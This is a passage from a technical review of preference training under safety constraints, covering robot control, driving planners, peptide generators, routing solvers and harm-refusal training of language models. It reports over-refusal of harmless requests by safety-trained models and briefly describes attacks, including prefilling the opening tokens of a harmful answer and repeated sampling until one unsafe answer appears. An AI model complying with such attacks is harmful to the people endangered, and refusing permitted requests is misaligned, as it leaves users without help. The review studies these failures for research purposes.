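| 5 | Stop at the goal | Less likely | None |

The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. Suppose a robot hits a shelf at step 3 of a five-step trajectory, and that trajectory loses a comparison. DPO's gradient therefore pushes down the log-probabilities of all five steps with equal strength. If an update lowers the probability of each step from 50% to 40%, the chance of taking all four harmless steps falls from 6.3% to 2.6%. If the winning trajectory begins with the same two steps, the pushes on those steps cancel. Step 4 was the right response to the collision, but it is still pushed down because the winning trajectory never hit the shelf and so has no matching step.

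With enough trajectories, some of the error from labelling each step by its whole trajectory averages out. Suppose the robot makes a mistake at each step 20% of the time, and a single mistake makes the trajectory unsafe. If trajectories have five steps, every bad step belongs to an unsafe trajectory, while a good step belongs to one 59% of the time, so the labels still distinguish good steps from bad ones. With 20 steps, the figure for a good step rises to 98.6%, and the labels hardly distinguish them.

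*TraCeS* (2026) addresses this by training a safety model on trajectories that each carry a single label, safe or unsafe. The model estimates how much each step contributed to that label, and the policy learns from these estimates instead of a hand-written cost function.

To see how one label per trajectory can be enough, suppose a model gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the five scores to predict the chance that the trajectory is safe. For the robot that hit the shelf, at least one score must be low. It can't be the score for leaving the dock, because many safe trajectories include that step and the model would mispredict them. The score for step 3 can be low because that step appears only in unsafe trajectories. The same is true of step 4, since the robot steers back only after a collision, so the model can't learn from the labels alone which of the two steps was unsafe.

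### PREFINE compares actions in the same state

In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) adapt DPO to a robot policy that already earns a high reward but often exceeds the cost limit. For each task, they select 100 safe trajectories with high rewards and 20 unsafe ones. A trajectory counts as unsafe if its total cost reaches a threshold.

DPO compares two outputs for the same prompt, but two recorded trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state. PREFINE therefore treats every recorded state as a prompt and samples a second action from the policy being trained. It labels the recorded action as preferred if the trajectory was safe, and the sampled action as preferred if it was unsafe. Verma and colleagues call the sequence of sampled actions a counterfactual trajectory, although the robot never carries it out.

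Each label still comes from the whole trajectory, and no program checks whether the sampled action is better or worse, so the credit problem remains. To measure the noise, the paper tracks the share of "mismatched" pairs, which fell during training from about 54% to 38% on one walking task. But it defines a mismatch as a pair with one safe side and one unsafe side, which is what a mixed pair should look like, so it is unclear whether the fall is an improvement.

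The loss also includes an imitation term, which raises the probability of the recorded actions in safe trajectories. Without this term, costs fell further but the reward collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps. This is probably because the rejected action in each pair from a safe trajectory is whatever the current policy would do, so DPO alone keeps pushing the policy away from its own behaviour, including the parts that were fine.

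PREFINE does not follow the feasibility-first order. Its goal is to keep the average cost under the threshold without losing reward, and according to the paper, preserving reward takes priority over reducing cost. It never ranks two safe trajectories by reward.

The table averages the results over 12 tasks. SafeDICE imitates safe behaviour while steering away from unsafe examples, and CPQ learns to predict future reward while penalising unsafe actions.

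| Policy | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| Imitation of the safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
| Preference learning without the imitation term | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| CPQ | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

PREFINE had the highest average reward of the trained policies and the lowest average cost. It took about 1.5 hours to train, compared with more than 10 for SafeDICE and CPQ.

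The abstract reports that PREFINE reduces constraint violations and catastrophic failures by over 60%. Average cost fell by at least 73% on every task, which is consistent with that claim, but the paper does not report how many trajectories exceed the limit.

According to the abstract, PREFINE also maintains the original reward behaviour. It did in AntVelocity, where the reward stayed at 0.93, but in BallRun the reward dropped from 0.95 to 0.41. In the recorded data for BallRun, the selected unsafe trajectories earned 1,022 on average and the safe ones only 276, so any policy that learned to be safe from these examples would probably have lost reward. In AntVelocity the two groups earned almost the same.

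### PreSA treats safety as a limit on the policy

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSA, which learns from pairs of short trajectory segments. Each pair is labelled with which segment earned more reward, and each segment is labelled safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if it uses more than its share of the cost budget for a full trajectory.

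SafeDPO would combine these labels into a single order. PreSA keeps them separate. Its preference loss, a version of DPO for sequences of actions, uses only the reward labels, so an unsafe segment can beat a safe one. The safety labels enter through a constraint. PreSA scores a segment $g$ by how far training has raised the probability of its actions,

$$q(g) = \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

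where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. If $z$ is the average score and $y$ is +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, the policy's probability of classifying the segment correctly is σ(y[q(g) − z]).

Gong and colleagues define a feasible policy as one for which this probability is at least δ on every segment. Training only requires the average over segments to reach δ, using an adjustable weight like the one in Safe RLHF. With δ = 0.95, the value for the BulletGym tasks, a policy could meet this requirement while getting 5% of the segments completely wrong. The constraint also applies to recorded segments, so it does not directly limit how often the policy causes a violation when it acts.

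They tested PreSA on 38 tasks in three groups. Each cell in the last three columns gives average reward, then average cost.

| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | SafetyGym, 21 tasks | BulletGym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, adapted to control | 12 | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.37 / 1.25 |
| Imitation of safe segments | 21 | 0.38 / 1.34 | 0.53 / 2.11 | 0.10 / 0.17 |
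| Single label: safe and preferred, or not | 28 | 0.03 / 1.22 | 0.23 / 1.27 | 0.00 / 0.09 |
| Imitation of safe whole trajectories | 31 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| PreSA | 31 | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 |

PreSA was much safer than the adapted Safe RLHF. Its average cost was 0.78 on the ten SafetyGym tasks selected for the paper's main comparison, but its average over all 21 tasks was above the limit.

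The strongest baseline simply imitated whole trajectories that were safe. It stayed within the limit on as many tasks as PreSA and earned more reward in SafetyGym and BulletGym. Gong and colleagues group it with methods that have access to the true costs, but in principle it needs only one label per trajectory, safe or unsafe.

Imitating safe segments was far less safe than imitating whole trajectories in both of those groups, probably because a segment can be harmless in itself and still lead into danger, like driving fast towards a bend. Short segments make it easier to locate the steps responsible for a violation, but they leave out what happens later. Shorter segments did not lower PreSA's average cost on the seven BulletGym tasks that the paper tested at all three segment lengths. The average was 1.05 with 32 steps, 0.91 with 64 and 0.90 with 128.

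The single-label baseline marks a segment as good only if it is both safe and preferred, much like the desirable class in trajectory classification. Its rewards were close to zero in two of the three groups. The policy seems to have learned little about the task because low-reward and unsafe segments were put in the same class. Trajectory classification may suffer less from this, since it sorts full trajectories by their actual rewards.

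One experiment seems to count against putting safety first. When Gong and colleagues removed every pair with an unsafe winner, the average BulletGym reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. They conclude that reward information matters even for unsafe trajectories. Having fewer pairs probably doesn't fully explain the worse results, since PreSA with only 500 randomly chosen pairs still reached a reward of 0.43 at a cost of 1.09. But the PreSA experiments did not include SafeDPO's alternative of swapping the labels when an unsafe segment beats a safe one, which worked far better than deletion for language models.

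On four BulletGym tasks, PreSA's average cost rose gradually as more safety labels were flipped, from 0.29 with none flipped to 0.43 at 10%, 0.71 at 20% and 0.91 at 30%. At 30%, PreSA exceeded the cost limit on two of the four tasks.

The team also collected human labels for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn, and had people judge the resulting policies. Averaged across the two tasks, the judges rated 85% of PreSA's trajectories safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on a single overall preference and 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF. If each method had 30 test trajectories per task, PreSA's lead over the single-preference policy is about five trajectories in 60. Separate safety labels may help, but the test is small.

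### A feasibility-first rule for groups of driving trajectories

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*, apply a feasibility-first rule to a network that plans a car's path from camera images and a navigation command. They build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that needs no preference pairs. For each scene, the policy samples a group of trajectories, 16 in this case, and a program scores them. The credit for trajectory $i$ is

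$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is its score. Training makes trajectories with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

Feasibility-First Pareto GRPO counts a trajectory as infeasible if it causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. It compares feasible trajectories on progress, time to collision and comfort. A trajectory is *Pareto-optimal* if no other is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. Only a feasible, Pareto-optimal trajectory can receive positive credit. Other feasible trajectories receive zero or negative credit, and infeasible ones receive an extra penalty.

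Here is how this works for a group of four, with an extra penalty of 1 and without some smaller adjustments:

| Trajectory | Score | Credit, plain GRPO | Credit, feasibility-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible and Pareto-optimal | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Feasible but worse on all three measures | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Leaves the road | 0 | −0.99 | −1.99 |
| Hits another car | 0 | −0.99 | −1.99 |

Plain GRPO reinforces the mediocre second trajectory because half the group crashed. The new rule prevents this. It also withholds positive credit from trajectories that make too little progress compared with a safe reference trajectory for the scene, so the policy cannot earn credit for a larger safety margin just by driving slowly.

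The order is strict as long as the underlying score does not rank an infeasible trajectory above a feasible one. NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests planners on recorded traffic scenes, already comes close to a feasibility-first order because it gives a score of zero for leaving the drivable area or for a serious collision. Plain GRPO therefore rarely rewards a hard violation, and the new rule has less to correct than it would with a score that adds up safety and progress.

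The two methods differ more when every trajectory in a group is infeasible. If all scores are zero, plain GRPO gives every trajectory zero credit and learns nothing from the scene. The new version gives each trajectory negative credit according to how severe its violation is, and adds a weak imitation term that pulls the policy towards the safe reference. It also gives these groups less weight so that scenes the policy repeatedly fails do not dominate training.

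Zhang and colleagues started training from two policies. One had learned only from recorded human driving, and the other had also learned from trajectories similar to those the first policy produced. The table gives NAVSIM scores out of 100.

| Starting policy | Before reinforcement learning | Plain GRPO | Feasibility-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving only | 86.5 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| With selected extra trajectories | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.1 |

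The rule added 0.7 points when training started from the weaker policy and nothing when it started from the stronger one. The method of selecting the extra trajectories had a larger effect. When the team chose them by score without checking that they resembled the policy's own behaviour, plain GRPO ended at 85.8 instead of 91.1.

Violations could have changed without this showing in the overall score. The paper does not report separate violation rates for its own plain GRPO runs, but it lists published results for ReCogDrive, which uses the same network with plain GRPO. ReCogDrive left the drivable area in 2.7% of scenes, compared with 2.0% for the feasibility-first rule when training started from the weaker policy. ReCogDrive's progress score was higher, at 87.3 compared with 85.9. These results suggest that the feasibility-first rule makes driving modestly safer but somewhat reduces progress,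 though the runs may differ in other ways.

The most impressive result comes from 658 scenes where an earlier policy had failed all five attempts. Plain GRPO solved 367 of them and the full system solved 440. The full system solved 93 scenes that plain GRPO failed, and failed 20 that plain GRPO solved, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. But the full system also includes the selected extra trajectories and three rounds of refinement, so the result does not show how much the ranking rule contributed. In NAVSIM, other road users do not react to the car, so all of these scores are limited evidence of how it would drive in real traffic.

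### FeaXDrive adds feasibility to the reward

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeaXDrive*, also use GRPO on NAVSIM, but they treat feasibility as one part of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{feas}}.$$

The feasibility term concerns curvature, or how sharply the path bends. A path is infeasible if it requires a turning radius below about 6 metres or a sideways acceleration above 6 m/s². Above about 6 m/s, the acceleration limit is stricter than the radius limit. At 10 m/s, the tightest allowed turn has a radius of nearly 17 metres.

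This is an ordinary weighted penalty, so the method does not follow the feasibility-first order.

| Policy | NAVSIM score | Curvature violations | Drivable-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 88.75 | 0.88% | 2.54% |
| Plain GRPO | 90.56 | 5.79% | 1.72% |
| GRPO with the feasibility term | 90.00 | 2.40% | 1.69% |

Plain GRPO reduced drivable-area violations, which the benchmark penalises heavily, but increased curvature violations more than sixfold. The feasibility term prevented about two thirds of that increase and lowered the score by 0.56 points. Plain GRPO also raised curvature violations in the team's reproduction of ReCogDrive, from 8.05% to 15.5%.

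A strict order could have prevented this only if the curvature limit had been one of the constraints. Zhang and colleagues don't include a curvature limit among the hard constraints in their rule, and they don't report how often their paths exceed it.

Wang and colleagues had more success with curvature before reinforcement learning began. Curvature varies smoothly with the path, so they could add excess curvature directly to the imitation loss and follow its gradient. This cut violations from 7.51% to 0.13% with almost no change in the score. The gradient shows how to correct each path, which is more information than a ranking of sampled paths gives. They then added a correction that steers the path back onto the road while the network generates it, which halved drivable-area violations but raised curvature violations to 0.88%.

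### Peptides that must pass every test at once

A cyclic peptide is a short chain of amino acids closed into a ring. Drug designers look for cyclic peptides that bind to a particular site on a protein, called a pocket. A useful candidate also has to close into a valid ring and meet several structural and biophysical requirements. If a generator met each of five independent requirements 80% of the time, only 33% of its candidates would meet all five.

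*FAR-DPO* (2026) fine-tunes generators of this kind with preferences between candidates for the same pocket, so the pocket serves as the prompt. A feasibility gate and a tolerance shape these preferences. The feasibility-first order stays intact if the tolerance applies only to small differences in quality between two feasible candidates, but it is relaxed if the tolerance allows candidates that narrowly miss a requirement, as the shrinking tolerance ε does in evolutionary search.

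*FAR-DPO* also anchors the policy to the preferred candidates, and it balances and reweights groups of targets by difficulty so that easy pockets do not dominate training. Zhang and colleagues do nearly the opposite in driving, reducing the weight of scenes where every trajectory fails. Extra weight on a hard target helps only if the generator sometimes finds a feasible candidate for it.

With two existing generators, PepGLAD and PepFlow, the method increased the share of candidates that met all the requirements at once, while binding quality remained competitive. The gains extended to difficult targets and to small numbers of samples. A higher share is useful because designers can screen candidates on a computer before making any of them. As with delivery tours, this means a generator that often fails can still be valuable, whereas a car that follows the first path its policy produces has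 no screening step to catch failures.

### Findings that agree across the fields

Preference training can damage behaviour that was already good, and keeping some probability on known good outputs helps prevent this. PREFINE lost most of its reward without the imitation term, and the comparison of training variants in *FAR-DPO* also supports this kind of anchoring. Both driving methods keep the policy close to its starting point. A likelihood term had a similar effect in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments.

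Cases where every output is infeasible need special handling. UCPO needed a separate loss, when trained from scratch, for samples in which every tour was late. In driving, Zhang and colleagues add a safe reference trajectory to groups with no feasible output.

The starting policy can matter more than the ranking rule. In driving, the choice of extra imitation trajectories changed the final score by 5.3 points, while the feasibility-first rule changed it by at most 0.7. In route planning, training from scratch instead of fine-tuning fixed UCPO's poor performance on hard 100-stop instances, while dropping the strict ranking order barely changed its failure rates on 50-stop ones.

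These comparisons provide little evidence that a strict order itself produces most of the benefit. Neither PREFINE nor PreSA tested a strict order, and FeaXDrive compared its weighted term only with plain GRPO. A direct test in control would train the same policy on the same trajectories in three ways, with swapped labels, a weighted penalty or a cost limit, and count how many new trajectories exceed the limit in each case.

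## Can the trained policy be relied on to obey the constraint?

Preference training can make violations rare but can't rule them out. A developer who says a policy obeys its constraint could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The ideal optimum never violates the constraint | A proof, with assumptions that hold |
| The trained policy rarely violated it in tests | A count of violations on many independent inputs, with a reliable check of each output |
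| The deployed system cannot violate it | An exact check, mask or repair step that acts on every output |

The proofs for SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues) and BSO (Nguyen and colleagues) apply only to the ideal optimum. Both assume that every safety label is correct and that the policy can adjust each answer separately, so neither proof gives the violation rate of a trained network.

Good training metrics are also weak evidence that a policy will obey the constraint. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one, the model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, yet it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. Its most likely responses were probably still answers that complied with the request but did not appear in the training pairs.

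Ranking new pairs correctly doesn't guarantee safe answers. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B with DPO, and it then ranked the safe answer higher in 86.1% of held-out pairs. A DPO variant that starts with easier pairs raised this only to 88.8%, but it reduced harmful answers from 45.9% to 9.7% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

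### When the label is wrong

Under a strict order, one wrong label can outweigh any difference in reward. In the wasps' nest example, if an annotator marks the petrol answer as safe, it ranks first because it is the most helpful of the four. With β = 1, the optimal policy then gives it 71% of the time. If the annotator instead marks the wasp-powder answer as unsafe, its share drops from 88% to zero and the policy always recommends a pest controller. Under a finite penalty, an answer wrongly labelled "unsafe" could still rank first if it were helpful enough.

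Unsuitable labels are common in the standard datasets. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. It judged 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe. It found a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one in only 11.8% of all pairs.

Much of this comes from using the labels for the wrong purpose. The PKU label that Kumar and colleagues used marks the safer of two answers, even if both are dangerous. "Rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful, so when a user asks for a senator's home address, the refusal is marked as rejected. SafeDPO avoids this by using a separate safety label for each answer.

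Annotators also make mistakes. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and careless or hostile annotators among the causes. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) found substantial noise in Anthropic's data, and removing the suspect labels improved the results of several training methods.

Even a correct label can leave out something important. In the driving experiments, plain GRPO made paths bend too sharply because the benchmark score did not penalise curvature. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) similarly reports that, after preference training, models that read images and text became hypersensitive to openly malicious requests but overlooked dangerous consequences. For example, someone who asks which cleaning products to mix may have no bad intent, but the wrong mixture gives off toxic gas.

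### Tests with deliberately reversed labels

DPO is sensitive to wrong labels because it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels. Once the policy has learned to favour safe answers by a margin of $u$ = 5, one pair with reversed labels gets as much weight as 148 correctly labelled pairs.

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses $u$ to limit this effect. After a warm-up period, it modifies the loss on a limited number of pairs that push against what the policy has learned so far, which weakens their influence. It also reduces the weight of the pairs with the highest losses without discarding them. The method needs no reward model or extra labels.

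Across four language models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, CompassDPO was consistently more robust than DPO and its established variants. This held with the original labels and especially when a controlled share of them was reversed.

CompassDPO changes the loss but does not impose a feasibility-first order. Combining it with a method that does could be risky, because a difficult pair can look like a mislabelled one. In SafeDPO's swapped pairs, the safe answer is preferred to a more helpful unsafe one, which may contradict what the policy has learned from other pairs. If CompassDPO treated these swapped pairs as errors, it would weaken the training signal from the pairs that matter most for safety.

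In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, tested another method, ShaPO, which trains the model to withstand small changes to its safety-related parameters. They reversed up to 40% of the labels and had GPT-4.1-mini compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. DPO's win rate fell sharply as the share of reversed labels grew, while ShaPO's held up better.

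The version of ShaPO that also used an external reward model did best, but that reward model had been trained on PKU-SafeRLHF before the labels were reversed. This version therefore had indirect access to correct labels that the other methods lacked.

Randomly reversed preference labels are easier to handle than many real annotation errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) points out that the chance of an annotation error depends on the content. When 5% of labels are reversed at random, most pairs similar to a mislabelled one still have the right label and outweigh it. But if annotators misjudge every answer about a particular drug interaction, the labels on that topic agree with each other, and a method that looks for conflicting labels won't detect the errors.

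### Weak categories behind a good average

A policy with a low average violation rate can still have high rates for some kinds of request. Kumar and colleagues broke down the results of ordinary DPO by type of harm, pooling three language models. The table shows eight of their categories.

| Type of harm | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |
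| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% |

Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts had a combined violation rate of 29.7%, compared with 16.5% for the others. Scarce data does not fully explain the violations, since illegal activity was among the most common training topics and still had a rate of 21.6%.

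*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each category its own safety margin, which rises while the model still gives unsafe answers in that category and falls once the model improves. In SafeDPO's terms, δ would differ between categories, so mixed pairs from the weaker categories would influence training for longer.

Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six other preference methods on two language models. Cat-DPO improved average helpfulness and harmlessness and narrowed the gap between the safest and least safe categories. Its XSTest compliance score of 77.5 suggests that it still refused many harmless requests.

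Cat-DPO treats safety as a separate constraint for each category, so good results on hate speech cannot make up for bad results on malware. This is closer to setting a limit on violations in each category than to strictly ranking individual answers. If there are only a few malware pairs, a larger margin makes the model learn more from those pairs but doesn't expose it to new kinds of attack.

The category labels may be wrong. *SHARD* (2026) trained a classifier to sort prompts into five types of harm. Its F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed cases, ranged from 0.945 for general harm and misuse to 0.857 for privacy and property. The lower score probably reflects a shortage of training examples. A method that sets a margin for each category may therefore have the least reliable labels where it also has the fewest pairs.

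### Inputs that differ from the training data

Kumar and colleagues took three models whose built-in safety training had been removed, trained them with DPO on the cleaned pairs, and tested them on three new sets of harmful requests. Before DPO training, the models gave harmful answers to 73–94% of requests, depending on the model and test set. After it, the average was 23.5%.

Deliberate attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time on average. In one attack, the attacker writes the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. This worked on 34–60% of attempts. Safety training often acts mainly on the opening words of an answer, which the attacker supplies in this case.

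The results also varied between training runs. Kumar and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds. For Qwen3-8B, the 45.9% rate on AdvBench had a standard deviation of 10.3 percentage points. A developer therefore has to test the trained network they will deploy, because results from another run of the same method may not apply to it.

New inputs do not always produce more violations. To test ShaPO, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on PKU-SafeRLHF and evaluated it on four other benchmarks. The table gives the share of answers that one automatic judge, MD-Judge, classified as harmful. Dr.DPO is a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels.

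| Test prompts | DPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, as in training | 26.6% | 4.4% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 14.2% | 1.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 23.1% | 4.6% |
| SaladBench | 31.6% | 3.5% |
| HarmBench | 41.0% | 2.0% |

Dr.DPO stayed below 5% throughout, so much of the safety gain can carry over to new prompts with a suitable loss. But the main results do not cover over-refusal, and a policy that refused every request would score 0% on all five sets.

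*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) left one demographic group out of the DPO training data for a small Llama model. In the held-out test, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 32% to 73%. In a separate experiment that left out one attack strategy, resistance to that strategy rose from 6% to 39%. The model had learned something general about harm, but the unfamiliar strategy still worked 61% of the time.

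### What a clean test proves

Suppose a policy produces no violations in 200 independent trials. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{200}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 1.5%. The test therefore rules out rates above roughly 1.5% at 95% confidence, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

If a policy never violates its constraint in testing, the upper limit on its violation rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a violation, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. SafeDPO scored perfectly on the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, though with more over-refusal, and its violation rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

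The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. The trials must also be independent, so 20 versions of each of 10 questions do not count as 200 trials. The limit is higher for each category taken separately. If the 200 prompts cover ten types of harm equally, each type has only 20 trials, and even if none of them produced a violation, the true violation rate for that type could be nearly 14%.

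Repeated sampling helps in the route-planning tests, where one punctual tour among 400 samples counts as a success. With a language model it increases the risk, because someone seeking dangerous advice needs only one unsafe answer. If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of producing an unsafe answer, 100 independent attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one.

All these figures assume that the judge detects every violation. Kumar and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 200 answers. Annotators considered 13 of the 100 answers it had labelled safe to be unsafe. If the same share applied to every answer the judge passed, the reported average of 23.5% for DPO would rise to about 33%. That estimate is probably too high, because the sample included answers from models without safety training, but the judge clearly misses some harm.

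The choice of judge can reverse the conclusion about whether training made a model safer. Yang and colleagues scored the same HarmBench answers with MD-Judge and with a safety model from Nvidia. According to MD-Judge, DPO reduced Llama-3-8B's share of harmful answers from 87.5% to 41.0%, but according to Nvidia's model, the share rose from 23.5% to 28.5%.

### Enforcing the constraint during generation

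If a program can check a constraint exactly, the system can enforce it whatever the policy has learned. The simplest way is to check every output and discard the infeasible ones. In a routing problem, for example, the system would then never return a late tour, although it may sometimes have no tour to return.

Drawing more samples reduces failures but may not eliminate them. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists results for an earlier language-model solver that had to choose points in a network so that no two were directly connected. It succeeded on 83% of problems with one sample and 94% with eight. If the samples had failed independently, eight attempts would have left fewer than one problem in a million unsolved. As with delivery tours, the failures cluster on particular problems.

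Masking illegal steps prevents violations earlier than discarding illegal routes does, but it can lead to poor solutions. Suppose a policy turns left 90% of the time, and after a left turn it gives the only legal next step a probability of 1%. Every route that starts with a right turn is legal. If illegal routes are discarded, about 8% of the remaining routes start with a left turn. With masking, 90% still do, and the mask then forces all of them into the step that had a probability of 1%.

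Liu and colleagues' system, FALCON, combines masking with repair. A language model writes solutions to seven kinds of optimisation problem, including delivery tours and factory schedules. Before the model writes each token, a program blocks any token that could not continue a correctly formatted answer. This is called *constrained decoding*. For a tour with 50 stops, the program allows only stop numbers from 0 to 49, with the brackets and commas in the right places.

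A correctly formatted tour can still visit one stop twice and miss another. A repair step then removes the duplicate and inserts the missing stop where it adds the least distance. For a fleet of vehicles, it also splits any route that exceeds a vehicle's capacity.

Liu and colleagues define a repair as a procedure that makes any well-formed answer feasible and leaves feasible answers unchanged, so the guarantee of 100% feasibility follows from the definition. The definition also requires that a repair move the solution by at most $\alpha v$, where $v$ measures the violation. If each unit of movement worsens the objective by at most $L$, the repair worsens it by at most $L\alpha v$.

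Preference training in FALCON works much like BOPO and ranks only feasible solutions. The loss therefore contains no pairs of a feasible and an infeasible solution, so it does not need a rule that ranks the feasible one first.

The table shows what happened without some of the components. "Gap" is how much more the solutions cost than those of a conventional solver.

| System | Tours: feasible | Gap | Vehicle routes: feasible | Gap |
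|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of solver solutions only | 89% | 2.30% | 59% | 6.02% |
| FALCON without preference training | 100% | 1.85% | 100% | 5.89% |
| FALCON without repair | 94% | 0.89% | 85% | 3.41% |
| Full FALCON | 100% | 0.92% | 100% | 3.52% |

Repair guarantees that solutions obey the constraint, while most of the improvement in quality comes from preference training. The gaps are slightly smaller without repair, probably because they exclude the problems on which the system failed. The full system repaired about 3% of tours but 13% to 19% of solutions to the harder vehicle-routing and job-shop problems.

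This approach requires a repair that always works. If a tour only has to visit every stop, any order will do, and an overloaded route can be split as long as more vehicles are available. With one van and fixed time windows, even deciding whether a punctual tour exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The repair module for time windows that Bi, Cao and colleagues trained left very few instances unsolved, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed. A system for such problems can be designed never to return a late tour, but it may sometimes return no tour at all.

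An exact check is also only as reliable as its data. A planner can guarantee that a tour is punctual according to the travel times in its database, but a traffic jam can still make the van late.

### Why harm in free text is different

A program can check whether an answer has the right format or contains a banned word, but it has no exact test for harm, because the same instructions can be safe in one context and dangerous in another. Developers have to rely on people, or on models that learned from examples, to judge harm. Kumar and colleagues compared four automatic judges with human labels, and the best matched the labels on only 93% of answers.

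Intervening during generation has the same weakness. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) describes a method that estimates the risk of each type of harm by measuring whether the model's internal state is closer to the average for safe or unsafe examples. The method sets its thresholds on held-out examples, and an unsafe answer that falls below the threshold receives a risk score of zero.

Such filters can still reduce harm considerably. If a policy gives unsafe answers 1% of the time and a filter catches 90% of them, unsafe answers get through 0.1% of the time. But a filter trained on the same data as the policy may catch fewer, because it may miss the same kinds of harm.
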